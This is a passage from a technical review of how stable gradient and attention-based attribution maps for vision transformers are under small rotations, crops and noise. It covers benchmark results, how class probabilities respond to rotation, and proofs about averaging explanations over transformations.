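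A score of 0.87 is still some way from perfect. One of the eight transformations leaves the image unchanged and always scores 1 for a deterministic method, so the average over the other seven is 0.85. At a cosine similarity of 0.85, the part of the new map that does not match the old one is about 60% as long as the part that does. In five of the poorer cases for DeepLift on STL10, the similarity fell to between 0.66 and 0.72 while the predictions hardly changed.

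A second experiment is closer to a ViT's situation. Crabbé and van der Schaar took their shift-invariant networks for heartbeat recordings and clothing pictures and removed the averaging over positions. The next layer then had a separate weight for every feature at every position, so the design no longer guaranteed that the output would stay the same after a shift. They trained one version with randomly shifted examples and another without. The first became almost invariant, but its attribution maps lost much of their equivariance. A ViT's stability under rotation is also mostly learned, so there is reason to expect the same failure there.

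Their fifth guideline is not to assume a linear relationship between the invariance of a model and the equivariance of its maps. A method that works for an exactly invariant model may fail for one that is 99% invariant. This agrees with the mathematics of the previous section.

Part of the non-linearity may come from how Crabbé and van der Schaar measured invariance, though. They used the cosine similarity between the two lists of class probabilities, which can stay high even when the model's confidence changes noticeably. If a two-class model goes from 98% to 90% confidence, the cosine similarity is still 0.996. But the gap between its two logits falls from 3.9 to 2.2, and most maps explain the logits. Crabbé and van der Schaar themselves expect a faithful map of a nearly invariant model to keep a high but imperfect score.

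These networks have no patch grid, so a map can lose equivariance even without one. The experiments do not estimate how much equivariance a ViT's map would lose when a photograph is rotated by 5 degrees.

### Max-Sensitivity scores on ViTs

The broadest measurements of map stability on ViTs come from the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, which covers 13 attribution methods and 8 networks. It uses Max-Sensitivity, a measure of how far a map can move when the pixel values change slightly. Crabbé and van der Schaar write the underlying definition as

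$$\mathrm{Sens}(e, x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert e(x) - e(x')\rVert_2,$$

where $x'$ is any image whose values all lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original's. A score of 0 means that the map did not change, and there is no fixed upper limit. No program can try every $x'$, so Nishankar and colleagues drew three perturbed copies of each image. The true maximum can only be higher than what three copies reveal.

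The perturbation is effectively noise, which changes pixel values without moving anything in the image. One common software library sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas moving a sharp black-and-white edge by a single pixel changes some values by 1. Even a small rotation is therefore far outside the range of changes the definition covers. The measure also compares the two maps position by position, without rotating one of them back first.

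These are the average scores for nine of the methods on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and on two transformers:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (absolute value) | 0.770 | 2.692 | 1.240 |
| Input×gradient | 0.905 | 3.291 | 1.390 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.242 | 0.699 | 0.638 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.887 | 1.110 | 1.114 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.273 | 1.939 | 0.204 |
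| Grad-CAM++ | 0.189 | 17.176 | 0.206 |
| RISE | 0.327 | 0.186 | 0.273 |
| AttnLRP | not applicable | 0.926 | not reported |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.090 | not applicable |

Measured by Max-Sensitivity, the plain gradient and input×gradient are about three and a half times as sensitive on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50. SmoothGrad brings the ViT's score below that of the plain gradient on ResNet-50. This is encouraging for averaging in general, but SmoothGrad averages over noise and Max-Sensitivity tests with something close to noise, which gives SmoothGrad an advantage.

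Grad-CAM++ has the most striking numbers, with 17.18 on the ViT and 0.19 on ResNet-50. This variant of Grad-CAM gives each location its own weight, computed by dividing by a sum of second and third derivatives. Nishankar and colleagues argue that when every token attends to every other, the terms in this sum can cancel, which brings the divisor close to zero and makes the weight very large. This explanation fits their other results, including the finding that Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM are almost equally stable on Swin-B, where attention stays inside local windows.

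But the average exaggerates the typical case. In a rerun on 100 images, Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 had a median score of 2.03 and a mean of 18.1. One image scored 523, contributing roughly 30% of that mean, and 12 of the maps were constant. Grad-CAM averaged 0.27 in the same rerun, compared with 1.94 in the main results. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this sevenfold difference to the choice of software and target layer. Twofold or threefold differences between methods in the table therefore deserve some caution, especially as the main results come from a single random seed. Across the eight networks, the best-ranked method, RISE, differed significantly only from GradientSHAP and LIME.

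Low scores also need careful interpretation, because the three most stable methods on ViT-B/16, attention rollout, RISE and SmoothGrad, also produce the maps with the most evenly spread scores. Rollout's maps are the nearly flat ones described in the first section. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, weighted by the model's output.

In the benchmark, VarGrad, which maps the variance of gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored 73.5 on Swin-B, which computes attention within windows, but only 0.86 on PVT-v2, a transformer without such windows. Nishankar and colleagues hypothesise that noise makes tokens near a window's edge cross the boundary. This can't be right as stated, because noise does not move tokens. Rotation does carry parts of an object from one window to another, so the explanation is more relevant to rotation than to the test that prompted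 it.

Max-Sensitivity only partly predicted equivariance when Crabbé and van der Schaar compared it with their equivariance score on 1,000 heartbeat recordings, using the nearly shift-invariant network. Recordings with more sensitive maps tended to have less equivariant ones, but the correlation ranged from −0.62 for Integrated Gradients to −0.23 for Feature Ablation, which blanks out one input value at a time. Sensitivity therefore accounts for between about 5% and 38% of the variation in equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the two measures should complement each other.

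ViTs give another reason to keep the two measures separate. A map that consisted only of a fixed grid pattern would have a perfect Max-Sensitivity of 0 but would not rotate with the image at all. A high score is more informative, because rotation changes pixel values as well as positions, so a map that changes sharply under slight noise will probably also do so when the image is rotated.

### Cropping and zooming

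In *The Weighting Game*, Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) tested whether maps follow the image content when it is enlarged. They took a random square crop from each image in the validation set of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and enlarged it to the original image's size. They computed a map for the enlarged crop, cut the same region out of the original image's map, and correlated the two. Both maps explained the class that the model ranked highest for the original image. The equivariance score works the same way, but with rotation instead of zooming.

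The crops kept between 75% and 90% of the image. If these percentages refer to area, as they usually do, the content grew by about 5 to 15% in width and height. Enlarging a 224-pixel image by 10% about its centre moves the corners by about 16 pixels, close to the 14 pixels that a 5-degree rotation moves them.

Raatikainen and Rahtu used Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of the pixels and ignores the size of the scores. Unrelated maps would score about 0. The averages were:

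| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/32 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.669 | 0.593 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.908 | 0.886 | 0.634 | 0.459 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.908 | 0.882 | 0.505 | 0.475 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.878 | 0.777 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.132 | 0.107 |

With every method, the maps followed the crop less well on the two transformers than on the two convolutional networks. Coarse resolution can't fully explain this, because the first four methods start from a 7 × 7 grid of scores on all four networks. Raatikainen and Rahtu suggest that the transformers' late layers draw on more local parts of the image. They also observe that ResNet-50's maps are more spread out, and broad patches of high scores overlap more easily after a small misalignment.

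They also ran a gentler test. They turned each still image into a 150-frame video in which a virtual camera zooms in by a factor of 1.5 and back out, then correlated the maps of consecutive frames. If the zoom is steady, each frame moves the corners by less than a pixel. Grad-CAM scored 0.966 on ViT-B/32 and 0.961 on ResNet-50. So its maps on the ViT were stable under very small movements, and were less stable than those on ResNet-50 only under larger ones.

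XGrad-CAM, by contrast, scored only 0.07 on both transformers even between neighbouring frames. Because its maps for two almost identical images are already unrelated, we cannot learn anything further about movement from the crop test.

Guided backpropagation is the method in the table most relevant to input gradients, because it works at the level of single pixels. It changes how the gradient passes through ReLU, the standard activation in older convolutional networks. ViTs normally use GELU instead, so unless the software changed GELU too, the ViT's scores measure something close to the plain gradient.

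Its results also hint at an effect of the patch grid. Between video frames, guided backpropagation scored 0.743 on ViT-B/32, higher than on either convolutional network (0.592 and 0.599). On crops it dropped to 0.132, well below both. A pattern fixed to the grid would cause this reversal. The video test compares maps without undoing the motion, so a fixed pattern stays aligned and raises the score. The crop test realigns the content, which shifts the pattern out of alignment and lowers the score. But the crops also change the image much more than one video frame does, and Raatikainen and Rahtu did not look for a grid, so this is only one possible reading.

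On ViT-B/32, Grad-CAM was more stable than Layer-CAM but less accurate. It put 26.7% of its total score on the right object, compared with 30.6% for Layer-CAM. Raatikainen and Rahtu conclude that a map needs a certain level of stability to be accurate, but that more stability does not always make it more accurate.

The crop test is the closest of these designs to slightly rotating a ViT's input image. It changes which content falls in each patch, moves content relative to the position embeddings and involves interpolation. Unlike a rotation, however, it enlarges objects and leaves their orientation unchanged. The averages also combine images on which the model's output was stable with images on which it changed, so some of the low correlations may come from maps that changed because the output did.

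### Rotating the image itself

Saranchuk and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Effect of Rotation Angle in Self-Supervised Pre-training is Dataset-Dependent*, rotated images through a full circle and computed a SmoothGrad map at every degree. They used 75 images from each of three medical datasets: brain scans, lung X-rays and pictures of gut polyps. They had trained their network, a ResNet-50, without labels to recognise different versions of the same image.

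They compared each map with an expert's outline of the tumour, lung or polyp, using the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their areas. The average score hardly changed with the angle, staying between 0.627 and 0.658 for the brain scans, 0.470 and 0.476 for the lungs, and 0.346 and 0.360 for the polyps.

The small variation repeated every 90 degrees. Maps for the brain scans scored highest at quarter-turns, whereas maps for the other two datasets scored lowest there. Saranchuk and Guerzhoy suspected that edge directions gave the network a shortcut for some angles, but their check did not support this. Interpolation could explain the 90-degree period, since a rotation by 95 degrees blends pixels exactly as a rotation by 5 degrees does, but it would have to improve the maps in two datasets and worsen them in the third.

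The Dice score can stay steady even if the maps do not follow the image. Suppose that the map covers exactly the left half of a tumour at one angle and the right half at the next. Both maps have a Dice score of 0.67, but they share no pixels. The sweep includes all the small angles of interest, but a test of equivariance would have to compare the maps with each other. The sweep also did not use a ViT.

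The direct evidence on rotation for ViTs consists mostly of examples. The comparison by Wróbel and colleagues in the first section combines a 5-degree rotation with shifts. *ASCENT-ViT* (2025), a framework for teaching ViTs human-annotated concepts, shows images of birds that were rotated and also cropped or flipped. Its maps still mark the front and back of the wing in one case and the eyes and beak in the other. The model was trained to locate these annotated parts, so its success is weak evidence about gradient maps of an ordinary classifier.

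*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers that use windows or reduce resolution between layers. It proves that the resulting maps are exactly equivariant under certain conditions and confirms this to floating-point precision. Equivariance can't hold that precisely for a 5-degree rotation, because interpolation alone introduces much larger errors.

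*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), a study of retraining, shows maps for transformed images next to the model's predictions. In one example, the model without the extra training labels a rotated milk can as a cocktail shaker. Because the model's prediction changed, its map would be expected to change too.

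## How class probabilities respond when the image is rotated

Whether the attribution method causes an unstable map depends on how much the model's output changes when the image is rotated. Wróbel and colleagues measured this change for three ViTs and cite the result in support of averaging over rotations of up to 20 degrees in either direction. Their measure could miss large output changes for a sizeable minority of images, and tests of larger ViTs at 45 and 90 degrees suggest that such a minority exists.

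### DAVE's measurement on 6,000 images

Wróbel and colleagues drew 6,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and rotated them by angles from −180 to 180 degrees. They tested ViT-B/16, DeiT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, three Base-size networks with different training recipes. For each image $x$ and angle $\theta$, they computed

$$\Delta(\theta) = \big|\,p_c(R_\theta x) - p_c(x)\,\big|,$$

where $R_\theta x$ is the rotated image and $p_c$ is the probability of a target class. At each angle, they plotted the median of $\Delta$ over the images and the interquartile range, which runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

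The paper describes the class probabilities of all three models as relatively stable over a broad range of angles, with smaller changes between −20 and 20 degrees. It plots the curves but doesn't tabulate the values or set a threshold for what counts as small.

With 6,000 images, sampling error is unlikely to matter much. The shape of the curve is harder to interpret because each image is compared with its own upright version, so $\Delta$ is exactly zero at 0 degrees and any model whose output changes gradually will show a dip there. Smaller changes near 0 degrees than at 90 are therefore weak evidence for a stable region. A low value at 20 degrees, or a flat stretch that ends near 20 degrees, would be better evidence.

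### How the measure can hide a large change

The saturation of softmax near 1 is easy to quantify. With two classes, the probability depends only on the margin $m$, the target's logit minus the other one: $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and about 0.0025 at a margin of 6. A small change in the margin therefore has about 100 times less effect on a confident prediction than on an undecided one. In the three invented cases below, rotation lowers the margin by 2 each time:

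| Margin, upright → rotated | Probability, upright → rotated | $\Delta$ | Does the predicted class change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 4 | 0.998 → 0.982 | 0.016 | No |
| 1 → −1 | 0.731 → 0.269 | 0.462 | Yes |
| −2.2 → −4.2 | 0.100 → 0.015 | 0.085 | No, it was already the other class |

Probability can't fall below zero, so the image in the last case, which starts at 0.1, can lose at most 0.1, however badly the rotation disrupts the model. This limit matters because Wróbel and colleagues don't specify whether the target class is the true label or the model's own prediction. If it is the true label, every misclassified image starts below 0.5. For a model that is right on 84% of images, those misclassified images would make up 16% of the sample.

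Adding the same amount to every logit also leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If rotation changes two logits from 6 and 0 to 3 and −3, the probabilities stay the same, but the target's logit halves. Most attribution maps are computed from the target's logit, which can therefore change while $\Delta$ stays at zero.

The median obscures more of the large changes. In the table, the median $\Delta$ is 0.085 even though one image in three changes class. The interquartile range helps only partly, because a quarter of the images lie above its upper edge. The model could change its prediction completely on nearly all of those images without moving that edge.

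A summary at each angle also cannot show whether the same images fail at every angle. If a different 10% of images fails at each of five angles, half the images fail at one of them, even though the median looks harmless at all five. Tests that follow individual images suggest this is a real concern.

### How many images a classifier gets wrong after rotation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated ImageNet pictures by up to 30 degrees and classified them with ResNet-50. The network classified 76.0% of the upright images correctly, and 67.9% after one random rotation. When they tried 31 angles per image, spaced 2 degrees apart, and counted an image as correct only if the network was right at all of them, accuracy fell to 45.0%.

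So the network classified 31% of the images correctly when upright but incorrectly for at least one angle, which is about two in five of the images it got right when upright. To produce the 8-point loss in accuracy under random rotation, the network must misclassify these images at roughly a quarter of the angles or more, on average.

The angles at which the network misclassified an image did not form one continuous range. As the angle increased, its prediction for a single image could go from right to wrong and back to right. A smooth median curve over thousands of images is therefore weak evidence that the response is smooth for any one of them.

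ResNet-50 is an old network without attention, so these numbers don't transfer directly to ViTs. Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, tested larger ViTs, including public DeiT III weights, and compared them with ViTs whose design makes the output exactly invariant to quarter-turns. These are the losses in ImageNet accuracy alongside those for ResNet-50:

| Network | Rotation | Change in accuracy (points) |
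|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random, up to 30 degrees either way | −8.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Worst of 31 angles, up to 30 degrees either way | −31.0 |
| DeiT III, ViT-L/16 | Random quarter-turns | −13.4 |
| DeiT III, ViT-H/14 | Random quarter-turns | −12.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 45 degrees | −13.3 |
| ViT-H/16 | 45 degrees | −13.1 |
| Invariant ViT-L/16 | Random quarter-turns | 0.0 |
| Invariant ViT-L/16 | 45 degrees | −5.7 |
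| Invariant ViT-H/16 | 45 degrees | −5.4 |

The quarter-turn figures may understate the effect of rotation. If the random choice includes leaving the image upright, a quarter of the images were not rotated, and the loss among the rest is about 17 or 18 points. Nordström and colleagues don't name the training recipe for the models they tested at 45 degrees, but it was probably the self-supervised DINOv2 recipe, since their DeiT III version of ViT-H uses 14-pixel patches.

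These losses are compatible with Wróbel and colleagues' description of their models as stable over a broad range. A 13-point drop in accuracy means that at least 13% of the images went from right to wrong, and those images could all lie above the upper edge of the interquartile range. The two groups tested different models, so this is only a possible reconciliation.

None of these tests measures a ViT's accuracy between 0 and 20 degrees, the range that matters for DAVE. The closest evidence is about much smaller rotations. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how fast a classifier's output begins to change as rotation starts. For a class output $f$, the Lie derivative is

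$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{d\theta}\, f(R_\theta x)\Big|_{\theta=0}.$$

They squared this rate and averaged it over outputs and images, so a score of zero would mean no response to a tiny rotation. Across 410 classifiers, including convolutional networks and ViTs, the more accurate models had lower scores. At equal accuracy, ViTs and convolutional networks did not differ significantly. ViTs have less built-in structure than convolutional networks, but this doesn't seem to make them more sensitive to slight rotations after training.

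The probability can change slowly near 0 degrees and still change a lot by 20. Suppose it is $0.9 - 0.001\,\theta^2$, with $\theta$ in degrees. Its slope at 0 is zero, but by 20 degrees it has dropped to 0.5. This shape is plausible for photographs, because a model trained mostly on upright pictures may be most confident when the picture is upright. Gruver and colleagues did find similar trends with transformations of up to 10 pixels. A 5-degree rotation moves the average pixel a comparable distance, 7.5 pixels, but a 20-degree rotation moves it about 30.

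A model's internal features may still register the rotation even if the class probability stays steady. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) extracted features from several vision encoders for pairs of original and rotated handwritten characters, then trained a linear classifier to identify which of nine angles, from 10 to 90 degrees, separated each pair. The classifier was right 93.3% of the time with DINOv2 features and 83.1% with CLIP features, against 11.1% for guessing. Handwritten characters are much simpler than photographs, so the accuracy on ImageNet could be quite different, but the result shows that these encoders do not discard the angle. If a classifier built on such features gives a steady answer, it discards the angle only at the end. An attribution map depends on the whole computation, so it may still change.

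### Training on rotated images

Some of the three models' stability could come from rotated images in their training data. *DeiT III* (2022) uses a recipe called 3-Augment, which applies one of three changes to each image: conversion to greyscale, inversion of bright colours (solarisation) or blurring. None of these rotates the image. *Vision-LSTM* (2024) retrained the smallest DeiT III model and lists horizontal flips, colour changes and two ways of mixing images, but no rotation.

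ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16 may have been trained with RandAugment, which applies random distortions to each image. If so, their training included rotated images, unlike that of DeiT-III-B/16. *DeiT III* notes that ViT training commonly uses RandAugment, and Gruver and colleagues cite it as an example of a pipeline where rotation is common.

Yet Wróbel and colleagues report smaller changes within 20 degrees for all three models. If DeiT-III-B/16 really is stable in that range, then stability there doesn't require explicit rotation during training. Ordinary training images already contain small rotations, because photographers tilt their cameras and animals tilt their heads. Comparing the three models' curves at 20 degrees would provide more evidence, but their training recipes also differ in other ways.

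Adding rotations to the training data has mixed results. Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random rotations of up to 30 degrees and random shifts. Accuracy under random rotation rose only from 67.9% to 69.3%, and accuracy at the worst angle from 45.0% to 47.3%, while accuracy on upright images fell from 76.0% to 66.0%. The network then did better on rotated images than on upright ones, so a small gap between the two can reflect poor upright performance. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image worked better, giving 76.1% accuracy on upright images and 61.1% at the worst angle.

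Ordinary rotation and shift augmentation raised worst-angle accuracy from 24.7% to 76.3% on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The difference suggests that the effect of augmentation depends heavily on the task.

ViTs can learn strong rotation invariance when the task requires it. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ViT on handwritten digits rotated by random angles over the full circle. Its test error was 1.14%, while six networks designed to handle rotation had errors between 0.68% and 2.28%. Nordström and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ViT-L/16 on images of white blood cells, which have no natural upright position, and found that rotating the test set made a negligible difference.

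Photographs are different because their orientation carries information. Nordström and colleagues built a version of their network that treats all quarter-turns alike in its first half but can distinguish them in its second half. It slightly outperformed the fully invariant version on upright ImageNet images, by 85.0% to 84.7% for ViT-H and 84.5% to 84.0% for ViT-L. They think the more flexible network does better because it can use the images' upright orientation. A ViT's class probabilities may therefore change under rotation partly because orientation is useful evidence about the class.

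Wróbel and colleagues also based their interval on ImageNet photographs alone. Gruver and colleagues found that models were less stable on test images than on training images, and less stable still on unfamiliar data such as tissue samples and retinal scans. An ImageNet model's output may therefore not stay steady up to 20 degrees when the model is applied to medical images.

### What fills the empty corners

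The blank triangles in the corners of a rotated image make up a fraction

$$1 - \frac{2}{1 + \sin\theta + \cos\theta}$$

of the frame for angles from 0 to 90 degrees. The fraction peaks at 17% at 45 degrees and returns to zero at 90. A curve of probability against angle therefore mixes the effect of orientation with an effect that rises and falls every quarter-turn.

Wróbel and colleagues don't state how they filled the corners. Even if they used zeros, the colour would depend on when the software rotated the image. Zero is black if rotation comes before colour normalisation, but if it comes afterwards, zero is the average colour of the training set, which stands out less in most photographs.

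Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the loss of content at the edges explained their results. They trained the network on images with enough black padding that nothing left the frame. Worst-angle accuracy was 23.8%, lower than the 45.0% without padding, so missing content was not the main problem. The rotated border of the photograph, fully visible against the black, may have contributed to the errors.

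Engstrom and colleagues also tried filling the empty areas with a mirror image of the picture. Networks trained with one kind of filling lost significant accuracy when tested with the other. A ViT trained on images with black corners could therefore look stable with black filling but unstable with mirrored filling at the same angle. Gruver and colleagues used mirrored filling for all their measurements, which is another reason not to compare the two papers' results directly.

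Nordström and colleagues' invariant networks give a rough upper limit on the effect of the blank corners. These networks lose nothing under a quarter-turn, which creates no blank corners and needs no interpolation. At 45 degrees they lose 5.4 to 5.7 points through the combined effects of the blank corners, the blur from interpolation and an orientation midway between the ones the design covers. Unless some of these effects cancel, the corners account for less than 6 points of loss in these networks, while the ordinary ViTs lost about 13.

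*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) tested VMamba, an image model that scans through patches in sequence instead of using attention. A variant called Spectral VMamba showed a similar pattern, keeping its accuracy at multiples of 90 degrees and losing it sharply in between. Here too, the intermediate angles introduce corners and interpolation as well as a new orientation.

Pasting the same blank triangles onto the upright image and measuring $\Delta$ again would separate the effect of the corners from the other effects of rotation at small angles. If the probability changes nearly as much as it does under a 20-degree rotation, the curve mostly measures a response to the filling. Reporting the change in the logit margin would avoid the saturation of probabilities, and reporting the share of images that change class would reveal changes that the median can hide.

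## What averaging over transformations can and cannot guarantee

An average of maps over every transformation in a group is exactly equivariant, even if the individual maps are erratic. DAVE averages only over small rotations and shifts, which do not form a group, so its average is not guaranteed to be exactly equivariant. That average can still change only slowly as the image rotates, but the same is true of maps that carry no information about the model.

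### Averaging over a whole group

To average over a group $G$, transform the image in every way that $G$ contains, compute a map each time, undo the transformation on the map, and take the mean:

$$\bar e(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} g^{-1}\,e(gx).$$

Mathematicians call this averaging the Reynolds operator. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (Zhou, Foit and colleagues, 2026) applied it to trained simulators of physical systems and often improved their predictions without retraining.

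Averaging the maps without first undoing each transformation would mix scores from different parts of the object. *EquiVLA* (2026), a framework for robot-control models, undoes the transformations for the same reason when it averages image tokens. Its alignment is exact for quarter-turns, which map patch centres onto patch centres, but approximate for other angles.

The proof of equivariance takes one line. Replace $x$ by a transformed image $hx$ and write $k = gh$, so that $g^{-1} = hk^{-1}$. As $g$ runs through the group, $k$ also takes every value in the group exactly once, and therefore

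$$\bar e(hx) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} g^{-1}e(ghx) = h\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k\in G} k^{-1}e(kx) = h\,\bar e(x).$$

The argument uses no property of the model or of the attribution method.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove a closely related result, Proposition 2.3 in their paper. Crabbé and van der Schaar average without undoing the transformations:

$$e_{\mathrm{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} e(gx).$$

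The same relabelling shows that $e_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is invariant. Invariance suits an explanation with no location, such as whether a concept is present in the image. A pixel map should not be invariant, because after averaging over quarter-turns, an object in one corner would be highlighted in all four. Rotating each map back before averaging turns the formula into the Reynolds operator, which makes the result equivariant instead of invariant.

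They tested the proposition on concept classifiers for heartbeat recordings and clothing pictures. The invariance score rose steadily as they averaged over more transformations, and it reached 1 when the average covered the whole group. The average is one explanation shared by a whole class of equivalent images, and it only makes sense if the model treats those images alike. They advise against treating it as a repaired version of the original explanation, and would rather use a method that has the right symmetry by design.

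The two-pixel model $f = x_1 + x_2^2$ shows why. Its gradient is $(1, 2)$ at the image $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ at the swapped image $(1, 0)$. Averaging over the swap gives $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$. These averaged maps are equivariant, but they don't show that the model treats its two pixels differently.

The averaged map is the exact gradient of a different model, $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2^2 + x_2 + x_1^2)$, which averages the outputs for the image and its swapped copy. By the chain rule, the same holds for any set of orthogonal transformations, whether or not they form a group. An averaged gradient map therefore explains the average output over the transformed copies. This is close to explaining the original output if the model responds to all the copies in much the same way. DAVE averages effective transformations instead of full gradients, so this identity doesn't hold exactly for it.

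### Rotated photographs are not as common as upright ones

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, give a condition under which the Reynolds average is the closest equivariant function to the original. They split any function into a symmetric part, which averaging keeps, and a remainder that averages to zero. One of their examples is a function of the distance $r$ and angle $\theta$ of a point from the centre:

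$$r\cos(r-2\theta)\cos(r+2\theta) = \tfrac{r}{2}\cos 2r + \tfrac{r}{2}\cos 4\theta.$$

Averaging over the full circle keeps the term in $\cos 2r$ and removes the term in $\cos 4\theta$.

Averaging is guaranteed to produce the symmetric function closest to the original function if transformed inputs are as common as the original inputs. Photographs don't meet this condition for large rotations. *Symmetry* (2024), a work on regression, points out that averaging then still produces a symmetric function, but the projection is no longer orthogonal, so the result may not be the closest one.

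Averaging can make attribution maps much less accurate. Suppose that the correct map rotates with the image, and that a method is exactly right on upright photographs but has an error of 1 on upside-down ones. Averaging over the two orientations gives an error of 0.5 on both. If the orientations are equally common, the mean squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If only 1% of the photographs are upside down, it rises from 0.01 to 0.25.

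It may also be correct for the model to treat the orientations differently. *Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation* (2026) describes how, in a statistical setting, averaging removes any true asymmetry along with the asymmetric part of the error. For example, averaging didn't improve Zhou and colleagues' simulator of shear flow, because the starting conditions in the data broke the symmetry of the underlying equations.

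### What the DAVE appendix proves

Wróbel and colleagues therefore restrict the average to transformations near the identity, meaning those that barely change the image. They replace the uniform mean over the group with

$$e_\nu(x) = \int \tau^{-1}e(\tau x)\,d\nu(\tau),$$

where the probability distribution $\nu$ covers only small transformations, such as rotations of up to 20 degrees either way.

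The proof of exact equivariance fails here because rotating the image changes the set of angles in the average. If the image is first rotated by 5 degrees, the average covers −15 to 25 degrees relative to the original, instead of −20 to 20. Zhou and colleagues observe the same problem in particle physics, where averages over a limited range of observer speeds depend on the chosen range and are not projections.

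DAVE's appendix proves two weaker properties. Averaging leaves a map that already follows the image unchanged, because its aligned copies are all identical. It also cannot enlarge the part of a map that doesn't follow the image (the non-equivariant part), because the mean of vectors of equal length can't be longer than that length. Wróbel and colleagues describe this as suppressing the non-equivariant part, but the proof allows that part to stay the same size.

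How much of the non-equivariant part survives depends on how quickly it changes with the angle. Let a component of the aligned map go through $k$ cycles in a full turn. Averaging over angles from $-w$ to $w$, in radians, multiplies it by

$$\frac{\sin(kw)}{kw}.$$

With $w$ at 20 degrees, a component with one cycle per turn keeps 98% of its strength, and the $\cos 4\theta$ term above keeps 71%. A component with nine cycles per turn disappears because each cycle spans 40 degrees, exactly the range the average covers. Averaging therefore removes components that change quickly with the angle. Slow components matter less for stability under a 5-degree rotation, but they can still misrepresent the model.

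*Equivariant and Invariant Reynolds Networks* (2021) shows that averaging over part of a group can sometimes give the same result as averaging over the whole group. For example, averaging a power of the first of ten numbers over the ten cyclic shifts gives the same result as averaging it over all 3,628,800 reorderings. For attribution maps, averaging over a 40-degree range of rotations would match averaging over all rotations only if every non-equivariant component completed a whole number of cycles within that range, and there is no reason to expect this.

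Horizontal flips are an exception in DAVE. The method flips each copy with probability one half, and the flip and the identity form a group, so the average is exactly equivariant under flips, apart from sampling error.

The proof also assumes that each transformation preserves the length of a map. Interpolated rotations do so only approximately, so averaging slightly changes even a component that follows the image perfectly.

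"Length" here combines the maps of all images, with rotated copies counted equally, so the result does not hold for each image separately. For example, if the map of an upright photograph has length 1, and the aligned maps of its rotated copies all point in the same direction with length 5, the average has length close to 5.

### Overlap makes even random maps look stable

Rotating an image slightly leaves most of the neighbourhood the same, and this alone limits how much the average can change. Write $E(\theta)$ for the map of the image at angle $\theta$ after rotating it back. The averaged map is

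$$A = \frac{1}{2w}\int_{-w}^{w}E(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

If the image first rotates by $d$, its averaged map, once aligned, is the mean of $E$ from $-w+d$ to $w+d$. Call this $A_d$. When $d$ is at most $2w$, the two ranges share everything between $-w+d$ and $w$, so that part cancels in the difference:

$$A_d - A = \frac{1}{2w}\left(\int_{w}^{w+d}E(\theta)\,d\theta - \int_{-w}^{-w+d}E(\theta)\,d\theta\right).$$

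If no single aligned map is longer than $M$, each integral has length at most $dM$, so

$$\lVert A_d - A\rVert \le \frac{dM}{w}.$$

With $d = 5$ and $w = 20$ degrees, the averaged map changes by at most $M/4$, whereas two individual maps could differ by as much as $2M$. When the average covers a full circle, the two integrals cover the same angles and cancel, which recovers the exact result.

The bound holds whether or not the maps are faithful, because it requires only that they have limited length. Suppose a method returned a random map at every whole degree, with all the maps equal in length and a cosine similarity of 0 between any two. An average from −20 to 20 degrees would contain 41 maps, and 36 of them would still be in the average after a 5-degree rotation. The cosine similarity between the two averages would be 36/41, or about 0.88.

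An averaging method could therefore have an equivariance score of 0.88 even if the underlying maps were not consistent at all. The score is more informative if a study also reports it for the individual maps, or tests rotations of at least $2w$, where the two averages share no angles. For DAVE that means 40 degrees, which is large enough for the model's own output to change. Wróbel and colleagues include a comparison at 40 degrees in their slides, combined with shifts of 50 and 30 pixels. Shared angles cannot explain agreement between averaged maps in such a test, though a single picture is again weak evidence.

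The example in the DAVE paper has less overlap than the 5-degree rotation suggests, because it also shifts the image by 20 and 8 pixels. DAVE averages over shifts of up to a tenth of the image, or 22.4 pixels either way. If it draws the shifts uniformly, the neighbourhoods of the original and transformed images share roughly 40% of their content, and unrelated random maps would score only about 0.4.

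Random sampling weakens the guarantee too. The bound applies to the exact integral, but DAVE estimates it by averaging over 50 random transformations. The typical sampling error can reach $M/\sqrt{50}$, or $0.14M$. The typical difference between two averages with independent draws can reach $0.2M$ from sampling alone, nearly as much as the $M/4$ that the bound allows for the rotation.

### Rotations remove a fixed pattern only in places

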